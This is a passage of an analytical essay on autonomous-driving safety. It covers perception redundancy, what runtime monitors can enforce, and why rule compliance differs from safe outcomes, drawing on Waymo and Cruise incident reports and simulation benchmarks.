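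Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect every object. They aim for at most one fatality in a billion hours of driving and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing. Independence reduces the amount of data needed. If each subsystem misses a dangerous object once in 32,000 hours and their errors are independent, both miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing that a subsystem meets this rate with 95% confidence takes about 95,000 hours without a miss.

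Now suppose that 1% of one subsystem's misses have a cause, such as fog or an unusual object, that makes the other subsystem miss too. The joint rate is then over 300 times the target. Testing each subsystem separately would not reveal this, and measuring the joint rate directly would take about three billion hours, which redundancy was meant to avoid. There is good reason to expect fewer shared failures when the subsystems use different physical principles, such as radar and cameras, but the rate of shared failures is still unknown. There is much less reason to expect fewer shared failures from two networks trained on the same labelled images. The two planners in *Mosaic* failed together far more often than chance would predict, and perception systems could well do the same.

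Hidden road users are easier to include in a proof than undetected ones, because the car knows which areas it cannot see. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, cite three collisions in 2023 and 2024 between driverless Waymo cars and road users hidden by a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV. Their planner tracks where a hidden vehicle could be. If the car saw that a side street was empty a second ago, any vehicle hidden there now must have entered since then, which leaves a much smaller area to avoid. The planner guarantees that the car will not collide with hidden road users who obey the rules. To isolate this problem, Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car perfectly perceives everything in its line of sight.

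### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced even with perfect sensors. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies programs that check the actions of AI software agents before they take effect, and its general result also applies to driving. A check that acts before irreversible steps and never interferes with compliant behaviour can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always show up within a finite history. The check must also be able to recognise which histories are still acceptable.

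A monitor can check the rule "never drive faster than 50 km/h" because a single moment at 51 km/h violates it. No finite recording can prove a violation of "eventually let the waiting pedestrian cross", because the car could still stop later, however long the pedestrian has waited. Adding a deadline, such as 30 seconds, makes the rule checkable. However, the wrapper may not be able to enforce a rule with a deadline. Completing a left turn within 30 seconds, for example, requires a gap in the oncoming traffic, which the wrapper cannot create.

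"Do not collide" is also a safety property, but detecting a collision as it happens does not prevent it. The wrapper therefore enforces a stricter rule, that the vehicle must always have a safe response available, and intervenes before any collision has occurred.

In Ray's setting, blocking an action is always a safe default, because an agent can't break a rule against sending an email by not sending it. A car moving at 20 m/s has no such default, since it will travel another 20 m in the next second whether or not the wrapper approves its plan. The wrapper can therefore reject a plan safely only if it has already checked what the car will do instead.

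## Why keeping the rules does not ensure a safe outcome

A wrapper that works exactly as its proof describes keeps the car within its rules, but people can still get hurt. Many rule violations also cause no injuries.

| | Nobody is harmed | Somebody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | A car brakes behind a braking lorry and stops with room to spare | A child runs out from behind a parked SUV, and a car driving below the speed limit hits her |
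| Rules broken | A car crosses a solid line to pass a broken-down van on an empty road | A driver fails to yield at a crosswalk and hits a pedestrian |

A violation measure correctly counts the driver who fails to yield and excludes the car behind the lorry. But it also excludes the crash that injured the child, so a planner with no violations can still have crashes like that one. It also counts the car that passed the van, although nobody was at risk.

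Counting harmless violations can also make the more dangerous planner look safer. Suppose that in 1,000 km, planner A crosses a solid line 95 times and follows too closely 5 times, while planner B does each 20 times. A has 100 violations and B has 40, but if line crossings are harmless and the same share of close following ends in a crash for both planners, B crashes four times as often. A developer who trains A to lower its total will mostly remove line crossings, because there are more of them.

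### Crashes within the rules

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to the US road safety regulator's file *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026). The federal accident investigators' preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026), gives her age as nine. The investigators found that the speed limit was 25 mph and that a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier, as quoted in Santa Monica Lookout. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). The child had minor injuries.

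On these figures, the car was well within the limit where it hit her. Braking at a given rate over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed, here about

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253.$$

A car travelling at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching her, since 15² is only 225. A car at the legal 25 mph would have hit her at about 19 mph, or faster if we include its longer reaction distance. All three speeds comply with the limit at that spot, but the outcomes range from no contact to a serious injury.

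NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day, the crossing guard and the other children nearby. An envelope can represent some of this caution. For example, Koschi and Althoff's method would add a hypothetical pedestrian behind the SUV, but it limits that pedestrian's speed to 2 m/s by default, and a running child would be faster.

Some hazards are not covered by the rules. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles after one of them, again with nobody aboard, encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that might be impassable, but the car drove on at reduced speed. The safe-distance rule does not apply when there is no car ahead, and slowing down makes a speed limit easier to keep. The car needed a rule for when to stop. As an interim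 remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. This works like the micro-ODDs of Koopman and colleagues and likewise depends on knowing which conditions apply.

### When the fallback does the damage

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) published two investigations that it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

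| Time from impact with the Cruise car | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her in the next lane | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 s | The car's collision checker predicts an impact | about 19 mph |
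| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 s | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then sets off again | 0 mph |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good | 0 mph |

The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian crossed its lane, because a learned predictor correctly forecast that she would be gone when the car arrived. A rule that only requires enough distance to whatever is in the lane would have allowed this. But Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to reduce speed when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car may therefore have broken the vehicle code before the first impact even though it kept a safe-distance rule.

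Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with the published times and speeds. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 m from where it later ran her over. At 17.6 mph, a car that starts braking after half a second at 6 m/s² stops within about 9 m. To stop in time this way, the software would have had to brake for a collision in the next lane, which it did not do. Koopman, citing a calculation in the body of Exponent's report, adds that even braking when she entered the car's lane would have prevented the contact.

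The dragging had a different cause. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used by the collision detector detected little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision and to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane edge mislabelled, so it moved on to find another place to stop, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped only because the pedestrian's body was making a wheel slip and the software detected a problem with the car's motion. Her feet and lower legs were visible in a side camera the whole time. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

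Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop away from traffic. A check of the pull-over path for speed, distance and lane would probably have passed it, because the scene data used for the check would not have included the person at risk. A moving car cannot use Ray's safe default of blocking the next action, but this car had already stopped. It started moving again before the remote staff could look at the scene, and they connected while it was moving.

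Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car stay put until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. This would sometimes leave a car blocking the road after a minor bump. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suspects that the criticism influenced the design.

The police found the Nissan driver most at fault. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leadership became fixated on correcting media reports that blamed its car for the first collision, and left the dragging out of its account to the press. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, but nobody pointed it out to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. A rule for assigning blame can identify who caused the first impact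 but leave out the part of the crash that the developer most needs to fix.

### Violations that hurt nobody

A van has broken down beside a solid centre line. To pass it at 5 m/s, the ego vehicle needs about 30 m, or 6 s, in the oncoming lane. An oncoming car at 14 m/s covers 84 m in that time. Passing is safe with 200 m of empty road in view but risky with 80 m. The ego vehicle breaks the rule for 6 s in both cases, so the violation measure is the same. A planner that never crosses the line avoids the violation by waiting behind the van, but other drivers then have to get around both vehicles.

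Close following is usually harmless because most drives contain no emergency stop. Take two cars at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, where RSS requires 36.3 m with the running example's values. If the leader slows down at 3 m/s² and the follower responds a second later at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 3 m. If the leader instead brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The initial shortfall is 16.3 m in both cases, and it measures how exposed the follower is to an emergency stop. In dense traffic, restoring the full gap also encourages other drivers to cut into it.

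A violation without a crash can still be serious. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars came to drive past stopped school buses. The cars were meant to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

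The rule about impeding other vehicles already existed, but it caused this problem only after the predictor changed. An engineer who reviewed only the list of rules would have found nothing new in the August release. Halder and Althoff's shuttle crosses the stop line for an ambulance by similar reasoning, which is correct in that case. Waymo's remedy was to rank staying behind the bus above getting out of another vehicle's way.

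Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to this behaviour, and it recalled 3,067 vehicles. Twelve passings without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because even if each had carried a 20% risk of collision, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing none.

The fix did not cover every way of making the same mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a score that compares the car with the traffic around it would not mark its behavior as unusual.

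The construction-zone incursions on US 101 also ended without a crash, but California's regulator called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto reports that Waymo has restricted its freeway driving in other markets too. Before the recall, cars had driven past signs that closed the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA (2026) dates the recall to a report of 12 June.

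### How closely violations track crashes

Bernhard's formula includes a factor for how often a violation leads to a crash, which nobody has measured on the road. For RSS, this factor would also change with the parameters, because the same driving can contain a few violations or hundreds depending on their values.

Simulation allows a more direct test because researchers can run the same planner with and without rules. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) provides automatic checks for 34 traffic signs and 5,800 test scenes built around them. In many scenes, breaking the rule offers an advantage, such as a shorter route to the destination along a road that the sign closes. The main score is the share of scenes in which the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

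Standard planners managed this in only 2.9% to 9.0% of scenes. They had no explicit access to the sign rules, so the result mostly shows that good driving habits do not substitute for reading signs. A high general driving score did not indicate compliance. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, had the best driving score of the standard planners but the lowest score for signs.

Smirnova and colleagues then added hard constraints, such as braking before a stop line, to the same planners:

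| Planner | Collision rate alone | Collision rate with sign rules | Obeys and arrives, alone | Obeys and arrives, with sign rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 21.0% | 15.9% | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| PPO | 27.5% | 16.9% | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL | 21.0% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2 | 43.3% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 67.3% |

Enforcing the signs prevented between a quarter and two fifths of the collisions. This is good evidence that these rules matter for safety, at least in scenes built around them. But most of the collisions still happened, even though the constrained planners obeyed the signs in at least 94% of scenes.

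The correlation between collision rate and sign score looks much stronger, at −0.93 across nine planners, where −1 would mean that fewer collisions always go with a better score. But five of the nine are versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, and a sixth is a planner that Smirnova and colleagues trained for this benchmark. With only the default Intelligent Driver Model and the three other standard planners, the correlation is close to zero. PlanT-2 crashed twice as often as CaRL but also obeyed the signs and arrived twice as often. The score also partly reflects collisions, since a car that crashes may not arrive. For signs that restrict the route, the correlation with collisions was only 0.07.

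The specially trained planner is a version of PlanT-2 that receives the signs as an input and learned from the best drives of the constrained planners. It obeyed the signs in 96.6% of scenes, and its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. When Smirnova and colleagues removed the signs' identity from its input, the score on a matched sample fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the planner was using the signs. In about a quarter of all scenes, it obeyed the sign but did not arrive. It obeyed one sign every time, but collided in 37.5% of the scenes with that sign and left the road in 28.5%.

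The benchmark gives the planner the signs directly, so it does not measure errors in recognising them. It also tests one target rule at a time, whereas Waymo's school-bus problem came from two rules that applied together.

### Safe driving that fails the task

A car can avoid every collision and still end up in the wrong place. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) define a mission by its required checkpoints, a destination, restricted areas and a budget for a resource such as fuel. In a highway simulator, they inserted faults into the high-level commands that determine where the car goes. A faulty command might skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste so much of the budget that the car can no longer finish the mission.

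Their monitor simulates the next few steps of each command and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or the rest of the mission impossible. They compared it with other wrappers in 108 runs each:

| Wrapper | Missions completed | Detection rate for mission faults | Restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex-style safety wrapper | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Collision-avoidance wrapper | 40% | 0% | 41% |
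| Mission check of the current state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission check of predicted states | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The two safety wrappers scored zero because they were designed without any information about checkpoints, restricted areas or the budget. Checking the current state detected many faults but completed no more missions than using no wrapper, because it usually reacted too late to save the mission. Looking one step ahead completed 52% of missions, and looking four steps ahead completed 72%.

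In 36 runs with a learned controller, the mission check also raised the completion rate from 28% to 75%, while the rate with a safety wrapper alone was 25%.

The monitor still failed in 30 runs. The fallback had taken over in all 30, and 24 involved a failure of ordinary driving safety. The fallback mainly slowed down and followed its lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. In separate runs without faults, the monitor rejected up to 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far it looked ahead.

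A closed construction zone is a restricted area in this sense, so a mission check could have rejected a route into one if the map or the perception system had marked it as closed. A wrapper that checks only distances would have let the car enter and then kept it a safe distance from the workers' trucks. The guard around TFv6 failed in the opposite way, reducing collisions but leaving more routes unfinished.

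### What rules can do that crash counts cannot

Rules let outsiders check a decision. After the school-bus incidents, Waymo could trace the behaviour to one conflict between priorities and state the correction in a sentence. If the crash rate rises after a software release, engineers still have to find out why.

Rules also determine who had to act. Without an agreed safe distance, the follower in a rear-end crash can claim the leader braked unreasonably hard, and the leader can claim the follower was too close. An investigator can check both claims if the distance and braking limits are on record. Assigning responsibility this way helps courts and insurers even when, as with the Cruise car, it covers only part of what went wrong.

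The strongest argument for rules is that violations can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Waymo's monitoring detected the first school-bus event on 22 September 2025, and all affected cars had the new software by 17 November. Serious crashes are too rare to give such an early warning, which is also why mileage is a slow test of safety.

Violations can serve as an early warning only if they plausibly lead to harm. Driving past a bus while children board qualifies because it is easy to see how an injury could follow. Stopping a little too far before a line doesn't qualify, although Manas and Paschke's formula counts it as a violation. Developers should therefore report violations by type and situation, and check after each crash or near miss whether any of them had increased beforehand.

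### The competent driver as the test

Regulators can also compare the car with a good driver. China published its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？*, from the Chinese car outlet 车市新探 (2026), the system must drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive human driver and must not create unreasonable risks for its users or others. The manufacturer has to support this with a safety case, a structured file covering hazards, operating limits, responses to faults and test data. Inspectors examine the file and the company's safety processes, and run confirmation tests. The standard also sets requirements for when and how the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which is where the Cruise car failed after the first impact.

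The UN regulation on automated lane keeping uses a similar idea, a competent and careful human driver. To apply such a test, somebody has to give that driver numbers. The UN reference driver brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s. Exponent cites research in which most drivers respond within 1.5 s to an obvious hazard directly ahead, and need 2 to 3 s for an unexpected one at night. The choice matters a great deal for the Cruise car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph when the pedestrian landed 6.6 m in front of it:

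| Driver | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Brakes at once, by Koopman's reading of Exponent's figures | no impact |
| UN reference driver | about 11 mph |
| Driver who responds after 1.5 s | 18.4 mph |
| The Cruise car | 18.6 mph |

The UN values describe a motorway driver and were not meant for pedestrians at night, so the second row is only an illustration. The Cruise car did about as well as the driver who needs 1.5 s would have, but much worse than the UN driver. Koopman objects that Exponent switches standards, comparing the car to a computer with superior foresight when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian and to an ordinary human when it fails to react in time.

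The dragging can be judged without numbers, because Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without looking. The car therefore arguably passes the test for the first impact but clearly fails it for the dragging, and a rule about following distance does not apply to either.

A competent-driver test can also cover the Santa Monica crash, where the car was within the speed limit but 17 mph may have been too fast for passing double-parked cars at drop-off time. Many careful drivers would slow down further there. How much further the car should slow is again a parameter, and until a regulator sets it, the manufacturer has to choose a value and defend it in the safety case.
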